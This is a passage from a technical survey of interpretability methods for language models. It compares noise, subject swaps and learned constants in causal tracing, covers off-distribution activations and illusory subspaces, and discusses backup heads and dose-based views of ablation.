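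$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\max\big(0,\, [M(X)]_Y - [M_A(\xi(X), A(X))]_Y\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,[M(X)]_Y - \mathbb{E}\,[M(\xi(X))]_Y}\right).$$

The numerator is the probability still missing after the restoration, and the denominator is the probability lost by hiding the subject. If the correct answer has a probability of 30% in the intact run, 10% with the subject hidden and 16% after the restoration, the recovery is $1 - 14/20$, or 30%. Because of the inner maximum, a component that raises the probability above its original level scores no higher than one that restores it exactly. The paper prints the outer maximum as a minimum, but this must be a misprint, because a minimum would turn every positive result into zero.

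Meng and colleagues used a simpler measure, the rise in the correct answer's probability in percentage points. On 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, hiding the subject lowered this probability from an average of 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, around layer 15, raised it by 8.7 points, almost half of what was lost. Restoring single MLP or attention layers had little effect, so the researchers restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP layers raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention layers by only 1.6.

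They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while processing the last token of its name. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.

### What each way of hiding leaves behind

Meng and colleagues hid the subject of each prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embedding of each subject token. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, and they repeated the procedure ten times per prompt. Noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings changed the predictions too little for tracing.

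A second option is to swap in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum". This swap is a case of counterfactual patching. Li and Janson proposed a third option, which replaces the embedding of every subject token with a trained constant.

| What replaces the subject | What remains of the original |
|---|---|
| Its own embeddings plus noise | The original embeddings, obscured by noise |
| A similar subject | Whatever the two subjects share, such as being a famous landmark |
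| A constant embedding | Only the number of tokens in the name |

Noise may remove less information than its size suggests. GPT-2 XL's embeddings have 1,600 dimensions. If the embeddings vary about equally in every dimension, two typical tokens are about 57 standard deviations apart, while the noise moves an embedding only about 3 standard deviations along the line between them. A program that compared the noisy embedding with every token in the vocabulary could usually identify the original. GPT-2 never learned to do this, so noise disrupts its predictions even when the embedding still contains enough information to identify the token.

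Like the IOI corruption that reverses the answer, a swap to the Colosseum gives the model evidence for a wrong answer, "Rome".

### Noise and swaps on factual recall

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swaps in 2023, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same number of tokens but different answers. For example, they paired the Eiffel Tower with Kinkakuji Temple, which is in Kyoto. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%. The researchers hid the subject with noise and, separately, with a swap. In each case they restored MLP layers at the subject's last token, usually five neighbouring layers at a time.

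Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, close to where Meng and colleagues had found one, but with swaps the peak was hardly visible. Across the numbers of restored layers tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Restoring several layers together also makes the peak look sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects of neighbouring layers. With noise and groups of five layers, joint restoration gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum. The peak therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers, since restoring layers separately produced only a weak peak.

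Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that noise exaggerates the role of these layers. In the larger model GPT-J, they found the opposite pattern for addition and subtraction: swaps concentrated the effect in fewer layers, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. A fixed adjustment therefore can't correct for the choice of corruption.

### Noise in the IOI circuit

The same study compared the methods on IOI, where earlier work on the circuit suggests which heads to expect. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, either by replacing it with "Mary" or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored one attention head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

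| Measure | Detected with both | Only with swaps | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | None | 3.0 |
| Probability of the correct name | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |

The methods almost agree if we measure the logit difference, but much less so if we measure probability. With probability, adding noise fails to identify head 9.9, one of the Name Movers. It also makes head 0.10 look harmful, although this head normally helps by signalling that a name has occurred before. Head 0.10 is in the first layer, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

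Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. In intact sentences, the Name Movers give "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they give 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". This is weak evidence of disruption, because removing the information about which name repeats might be enough to divide attention between the two.

In a more convincing test, Zhang and Nanda restored the S-Inhibition heads, which normally direct the Name Movers' attention away from "John". This recovered the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently also affected the Name Movers by some other route. They recommend swaps wherever suitable pairs exist, and noise only as a fallback.

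### Tracing with a learned constant

In 2024, Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with both noise and constants. They took their prompts from Meng and colleagues' facts and a later collection. On the test prompts, the average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% for the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with a constant. The lower probability with a constant fits the idea that noise leaves some usable information about the subject.

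The effect was also more sharply localised with constants than with noise. With constants, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the prompt's last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability. With noise, restoring any five neighbouring attention layers recovered at most 20.2%. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise.

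With constants, single layers also had visible effects. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone, well above the other layers. Researchers can therefore test combinations of non-adjacent layers instead of assuming that neighbouring layers work together.

Part of the higher peak may come from how the constants were trained. Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each component or group they traced, to minimise the probability still missing after restoration. This favoured constants that worked well with the restored component, while the noise was not tuned this way. But this doesn't easily explain why constants gave lower recovery for layers 15 to 23, where they were trained with the same objective.

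### Is the last subject token special?

Li and Janson also found evidence against the claim that the subject's last token is uniquely important. They restored groups of five MLP layers, either at all subject tokens or only at the last one, and compared the recovery.

| How the subject was hidden | All subject tokens restored | Last subject token restored |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Constant | 35.2% | 11.1% |

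With noise, the last subject token alone accounts for more than half of the recovery from all subject tokens, but with constants it accounts for less than a third. The earlier subject tokens therefore seem to matter more than Meng and colleagues suggest.

The answer also depends on the measure of success. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token with the total effect at the middle subject tokens. With swaps, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference.

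Meng and colleagues found exceptions themselves. When GPT-2 XL recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric", and when it recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows". In both names the first word already identifies the company. An average over many facts mixes these names with ones the model can't identify until the last token.

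### Localising facts in newer models

Noise is still commonly used, and studies that rely on it don't fully agree. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced facts in several model families. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers recovered more than MLP layers.

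A second test failed to confirm the result for Qwen. When Choe and colleagues kept those attention layers at their corrupted values while restoring the residual stream, recovery hardly fell. They concluded that this test didn't suppress attention strongly enough, so they set the layers' outputs to zero instead, which again pointed to attention. The case for attention in Qwen therefore depends partly on whether zero is a fair replacement.

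Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, also used noise, but on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They found the main effect in early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, while attention mattered less. They saw the same pattern in a LLaMA model and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one. Their result may differ from Choe and colleagues' because of model size or the way each study scaled recovery.

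*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies noise to models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks. It selects layers on one set of facts and tests them on another, which guards against picking a layer that stood out by chance.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) used swaps to find which layers must process the subject. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process her name and gave the layers in between activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. They looked for a minimal set of layers that still produced "German", and did this for 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

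Most facts needed several layers, which were often not adjacent. In about 80% of cases, the researchers also found a second set of layers that was enough to produce the answer. This conflicts with the idea that one layer, or one continuous block of layers, stores each fact.

To check whether the Bill Gates activations had influenced the result, they also tried giving the skipped layers the most recent representation of the original subject instead. The number of layers needed hardly changed, but in Llama the alternative sets now ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The replacement value thus clearly affected where a fact seemed to be processed, though it had little effect on how much processing the fact seemed to need.

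The wording of the prompt can also change the result. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings. The trace pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". These are only a few examples, but a method that finds where a fact is stored should give similar answers for all three.

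### No ground truth for where a fact is stored

Neither Zhang and Nanda nor Li and Janson compared all three of noise, swaps and constants, and the two studies used different prompts and measures, so we can't tell whether constants would agree more closely with swaps than noise does. A sharper peak also isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody has independently established where GPT-2 XL stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

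Editing a layer can test whether later layers can use a fact written there, but not whether the original fact was there. Meng and colleagues changed the weights of one middle MLP layer to insert false facts, and the edited models usually gave the new answers, even to rephrased prompts. Park and Jo found that edits worked over a broad range of layers, and that the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing.

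Editing a fact can also change how the model appears to retrieve it. Benz and colleagues successfully edited GPT-2 XL to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany instead of South Africa. They then converted the residual stream into token predictions after each layer. Before the edit, the first sign of South Africa among the top ten predictions appeared at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24.

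The meaning of "stored" is also open to question. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that causal tracing identifies what a model represents almost entirely by how the model uses information, rather than by what information its activations contain. A component may contain information about Paris that no later layer uses. And if several layers have to process the subject before the answer is available, as Hochman and colleagues found, the fact may have no single location.

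Researchers could still test noise, token swaps and learned constants on a small model built to store each fact in a known place, much as *MIB* uses a small transformer with a known IOI circuit. They could then count how often each method identifies the right layer.

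## When the replacement value misleads: off-distribution activations, unused pathways and compensation

Replacing a component's value can put a network in a state that no prompt would produce. The later layers still compute an answer, but that answer may reveal little about how the model normally works. Those layers may receive activations unlike any they received in training, the new value may produce the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, or other components may compensate for the missing one. Both optimal constants and matched-prompt values can cause these problems, though not always to the same degree.

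### Activations the model never produces

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that exchanging parts of activations will eventually produce an activation outside the normal range, for almost any shape that range could have. Suppose a layer's activations have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this, because any value of one coordinate can occur with any value of the other.

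Much the same happens when we patch one head from a matched prompt, because the heads around it keep their original values. An optimal constant can also be unusual because the head may not produce that value on any prompt.

The researchers also measured this divergence for three common interventions on language models. The first adds the difference between two groups' average activations. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a small number of features. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a rotation of the activation space to find directions whose values can be swapped between prompts to change the answer in a predicted way. In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. These measurements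 don't show whether optimal constants diverge more than matched-prompt values.

### When divergence does harm

Many unusual activations don't change the model's output. If the next step multiplies an activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result the same, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. More generally, a change doesn't affect claims about the model's output if the downstream computation produces the same output with or without it. But a change that alters the next layer and cancels out before the output can still mislead someone studying that layer.

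Grant and colleagues illustrate a harmful case with a small network they built, which recognises class A through either of two units and has a third unit that is inactive on every natural input. They take an activation from class B and add the average difference between the two classes. The network then answers A, as expected, but for one of the two class B inputs it does so entirely through the third unit. Someone who checked only the answer could wrongly conclude that the experiment had found how the network recognises class A.

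The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extension of the same network, a context signal can make the network answer C. The network normally ignores a signal as weak as 0.8, but after the intervention that signal is enough to make it answer C. On prompts without the signal, the intervention seems to work perfectly.

Another of their examples misleads both patching and optimal ablation. A network bases its answer on the sign of

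$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_3 + h_4),$$

and on natural inputs $h_1$ always equals $h_2$, so the two cancel. One input gives $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $y = 1$, and another gives $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and $y = -1$. If we patch only $h_2$ from the second input into the first, $y$ becomes $1 - 3 + 1 = -1$. The answer flips, as if $h_2$ carried it.

If we instead fix $h_2$ at any constant $a$, $y$ is $2 - a$ on both inputs, so $h_2$ looks essential under optimal ablation too. Yet fixing $h_1$ and $h_2$ together at the same constant does not change $y$. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in real models, but partial cancellation could distort results in the same direction. For example, GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers lower the logit of the same name that the Name Movers raise.

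One remedy is to train the intervention with a penalty on divergence, the distance between altered and natural activations. On a synthetic task, this penalty cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy, and the altered directions transferred better to a new set of classes. But even a small divergence can activate a pathway the model does not normally use, and Grant and colleagues did not resolve how to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

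### Testing detectors on planted pathways

Detectors are hard to test because nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by planting extra pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit reads a later layer's input along one direction and stays at zero unless the reading exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The models therefore behave as before on those prompts, but an intervention can push the reading above that value and activate the unit.

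The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". They tested each intervention with the planted pathways on and then off. If it produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

They first tried to identify these cases by measuring how far the altered activation lay from natural ones. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task. Wrong-mechanism successes were, if anything, closer to the natural activations. The effect of a change depends on how sensitive later layers are to its direction, so a small change can cross a threshold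 even when a larger one in a direction they ignore has no effect.

Liu and Chen's own detector looks downstream instead. It records the range of each later neuron on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then repeats the intervention with every later neuron held within its range. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $LD_\Pi$ is the logit difference with the neurons held in range, the score is

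$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median } |LD| \text{ on natural prompts}} .$$

Suppose an intervention produces a logit difference of 3, which falls to 0.5 when the neurons are held within their normal range, and natural prompts typically produce a difference of 2.5. The score is (3 − 0.5) / 2.5 = 1, so the part of the effect that relied on unusual activity is as large as the entire logit difference on a typical natural prompt.

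This detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Comparing whole patterns of activity with nearby natural ones raised the scores to 0.73 to 0.85 in some settings, but on the pronoun task Qwen stayed at 0.48 and GPT-2 at 0.57.

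We could apply the same check to an optimal constant by measuring how much the ablated model's predictions depend on neurons whose activations fall outside their ranges on natural runs. But it isn't clear which natural runs should set those ranges, because a good constant often makes the model split its probability between two answers, and few prompts in a task like IOI have that effect.

Liu and Chen also found that training an intervention tends to make it use planted pathways. When they trained DAS on the pronoun task with out-of-range pathways present, those pathways supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of its successes. In GPT-2, a penalty for unusual downstream activity reduced this share to under 5%. Optimal constants are also trained, so the result is a reason for caution about them. However, they are trained to match the full model's original predictions, whereas DAS is trained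 to change the answer.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues described a related problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). When researchers patch only one direction of an activation, and choose it by its effect on the answer, that direction can combine two others, one that varies with the answer but doesn't affect it and one that can affect the answer but never varies.

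For example, a component might output two numbers, $(d, m)$. Here $d$ is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", while $m$ is 0 on every prompt. The output is therefore $(1, 0)$ on a Mary prompt and $(-1, 0)$ on a John prompt. Later layers ignore $d$ and respond only to $m$, which never changes, so the component doesn't affect which name the model predicts.

Now we patch only the diagonal direction, halfway between the two axes. The part of $(1, 0)$ along the diagonal is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and that of $(-1, 0)$ is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. Replacing the first part with the second turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, -1)$. This sets $m$ to −1, a value it has on neither prompt, and later layers may switch to "John". Patching the whole output would give $(-1, 0)$ and leave the model's answer unchanged.

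Replacing a whole component with its matched-prompt value avoids this problem, because $m$ is 0 on both prompts. The problem remains with an optimal constant, because training can set $m$ to any value that lowers the loss. Restricting the constant to dimensions the head can write to doesn't help if $m$ is one of them.

In a reply, Zhengxuan Wu and others disputed how often such cases arise in practice. Liu and Chen's tests on unmodified models give some evidence. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. They also ran DAS while excluding the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, so that any success would be suspicious. When they ran this restricted search on subject–verb agreement at the final token in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes depended on unusual downstream activity. The illusion therefore seems rare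 in ordinary use and more common when a search must avoid the model's main mechanism. But the check on individual neurons can miss pathways that stay within normal ranges, so the true rates could be higher.

### Can constants create a circuit?

Li and Janson also considered a stronger version of their worry that optimal constants might activate unused mechanisms. With thousands of trained numbers outside the circuit, the constants might act like fine-tuning and make unrelated components produce the right behaviour.

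To test this, they built random circuits by including each edge with a fixed probability and removing edges that led nowhere. The circuits had 400–500 edges for IOI and 200–300 for Greater-Than. They then trained constants for everything outside each circuit and compared each circuit's loss with that of a circuit found by their search algorithm.

| Task | Loss | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
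|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Random circuits | 4.529 | 6.527 | 2.723 | 4.264 |
| | Optimised circuit | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| Greater-Than | Random circuits | 1.010 | 2.109 | 0.900 | 1.785 |
| | Optimised circuit | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

On IOI, random circuits had an average loss of 2.723 with optimal constants, compared with 0.176 for the optimised circuit. The constants were trained for only 200 batches, but a smaller check suggested that more training wouldn't help the random circuits much. The loss typically halved after the first batch for the optimised circuit, but not for the random ones.

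This rules out the most extreme worry, that suitable constants can make almost any set of components do the task. On IOI, random circuits have a loss at least 1.5 lower with these constants than under the other methods, but these circuits are still far from solving the task.

Random circuits are a weak baseline, though, because a circuit with fewer than 2% of the model's edges is unlikely to contain any complete route from the names to the output. The more realistic danger is a circuit that contains a spare mechanism which happens to work with the right constants. The search algorithm could find such a circuit because it chooses edges and constants together, and a comparison with random circuits wouldn't expose it. A harder test would compare circuits that solve the task equally well and determine which of them the intact model relies on.

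In the control, whether optimal ablation or patching better separates good circuits from bad ones depends on the measure. Optimal constants gave the widest separation on both tasks relative to the spread among random circuits, but patching gave the largest ratio of random-circuit loss to optimised-circuit loss. On IOI, random circuits had about 22 times the loss of the optimised circuit with patching and 15 times with optimal constants. On Greater-Than, the ratios were 85 with patching and 31 with optimal constants.

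### When other heads take over

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference on IOI fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the correct name to the output. The eight Backup Name Movers had taken over. Before the knockout, four of these behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

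Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found a similar effect when they ablated the Name Movers. The logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. Ablating the Name Movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Testing heads one at a time can underestimate the importance of both groups, because the backups compensate for the loss of a Name Mover, and a backup contributes little while the Name Movers are working.

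Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set $S$. If $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the predictions, the score for head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ with } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{ablating } u \text{ in the intact model}).$$

A head scores zero if it never matters or if it matters equally in both conditions. A dormant backup scores highly because its effect appears only once $S$ is removed. The paper proves that measurements of single heads in the intact model can be identical for a dormant backup and an irrelevant head, so no ranking based only on those measurements could separate them.

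With the three Name Movers as $S$, the score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. The ranking isn't accurate enough to use as a list of backups, since only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups and its average precision was 0.557. A researcher also has to know beforehand which components to remove.

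Optimal ablation may make compensation look stronger, because training favours any constant that makes other heads compensate. The resulting small increase in loss is misleading only if we read it as a measure of what the component normally contributes. With counterfactual-prompt patching, a Name Mover head patched from a matched prompt still writes a name, but the wrong one. Backup heads that respond to the absence of a copied name might then stay inactive, while those that respond to the loss of "Mary" might still activate.

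### Replacement as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different explanation of self-repair. They argue that zero, mean and resample ablation all change the strength of a component's signal by uncontrolled amounts.

They used pairs of statements that differ in one detail, so that one is true and the other false. Let a neuron have the value $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner. With the midpoint $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(a(x) + a(x'))$ and the contrast $c = a(x') - a(x)$, replacing the neuron's value with $v$ gives a dose of

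$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{c} .$$

A dose of 1 keeps the neuron at its own value, −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement, and 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it favours neither answer. Suppose a neuron's value is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and averages 3.5 over the dataset.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
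| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | 2 or 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Dataset mean | 3.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Random prompt's value | 5 | +2 | −2 |

Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement here and triples it on the false one, so it doesn't remove the signal from either. The mean only weakens the signal on the true statement and partly reverses it on the false one. Patching from the partner always gives a dose of −1, a full signal for the opposite answer. An optimal constant is also a single value, so it can give a dose of 0 on every pair only if all the pairs have the same midpoint.

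Ahmad and colleagues next measured how later units respond as the dose changes. They define a unit's contribution as the amount by which the preference for the right answer falls when they give that unit its value from the partner statement. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of unit $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. For example, with $\mathrm{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2.5$, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is removed and 3 when it is reversed. The unit responds to the signal in the same way in all three cases, but a researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see its contribution go from harmful to helpful and might conclude that it had changed its behavior to compensate for the ablation. Patching to a dose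 of −1 changes the contribution by 5, twice the 2.5 that removal produces.

The researchers tested 81 later units in four language models from different families. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the response at intermediate doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, but the response levels off beyond a dose of −1. The researchers chose the units for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may be different among other units.

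They conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present. On IOI, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed this pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' description of backups as dormant until needed. But their score compares only two conditions, with the Name Movers present and with them removed, so it can't distinguish a head that switches on from one that responds in proportion. The dose experiments are better suited to that question, and they support a proportional response for most of the units tested. Some of the heads and units that didn't fit the pattern may still be real switches.

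### Sufficient in one test, unnecessary in the other

Patching and ablation can disagree about a component even if nothing compensates and every activation is normal. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model in which components add their outputs to a shared sum and the sign of a score determines the answer. Let component $i$ have the value $\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$, and let $\beta_i$ be its weight in the score. Patching it from prompt $x_A$ into prompt $x_B$, and deleting it on $x_B$, change the score by

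$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(x_A) - \alpha_i(x_B)\big), \qquad \text{deletion: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching therefore depends on the difference between the component's values on the two prompts, while the effect of deletion depends on its value on one of them, so either effect can be larger.

Suppose three components, $P$, $Q$ and $R$, each have a weight of 1, and a positive score means "Mary" while a negative score means "John". The scores on the two prompts are 8 and −4.

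| Component | Value on the Mary prompt | Value on the John prompt | John prompt's score after patching | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| $Q$ | 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| $R$ | 2 | 2 | −4 | −6 |

Patching either $P$ or $Q$ flips the answer to "Mary", so each is sufficient to change it. Deleting either one leaves the answer at "John", so neither is necessary for that answer. Patching $R$, by contrast, does nothing, while deleting it moves the score by 2.

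Optimal ablation gives a similar result to deletion in this example. If the two prompts are equally common and the score determines the probability of "Mary" through a sigmoid, the best constant for $P$ is about −1.8. The scores become 3.2 and −2.8, so both answers stay correct, and the ablation loss gap is 0.03. Replacing $P$ in each prompt with its value from the other prompt gives a gap of 1.06. $P$ and $Q$ carry the same information, so the model performs well without one of them but much worse when they conflict.

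Khemais's model assumes that deleting one component leaves the others' outputs unchanged. But in a transformer, a head's output affects the MLP layer that follows it. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the theory predicted the effects of an ablation less well as this interaction grew (rank correlation of −0.83). The formulas therefore give a reason to expect the methods to disagree, but they don't provide a way to correct for the disagreement in GPT-2.

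### Retraining and dropout

We could remove the component and retrain the model from scratch instead of looking for a better replacement value. No activation would then be off-distribution, but the result would describe a different network, which might solve the task in another way.

Removing a component from a trained network and retraining the network without it can give very different estimates of the component's importance. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, found this in convolutional networks that label each position in a sequence. On simulated genomes, removing the blocks that let a trained network see distant positions reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining without them. On real genomes, the ratio was 16.1. The blocks also contained normalisation layers that summarised the whole sequence. Removing the blocks from a trained network destroyed part of this summary,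 while a network trained without them obtained it from its remaining layers. The two measurements nearly agreed in networks that normalised each position separately. Transformers normalise each token separately, so they don't have this particular problem. We therefore can't assume that ablation exaggerates importance by a similar factor in other networks.

Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, could instead teach a model to treat zero as a sign that a component is absent. Ordinary dropout usually zeroes individual activations, so training would have to drop whole heads for this to work on them. But Li and Janson note that such training also encourages several components to do the same work. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout may be why GPT-2 small has backup heads, though they didn't test this. Ablating any single head might therefore reveal very little in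 a model trained to give zero a clear meaning.
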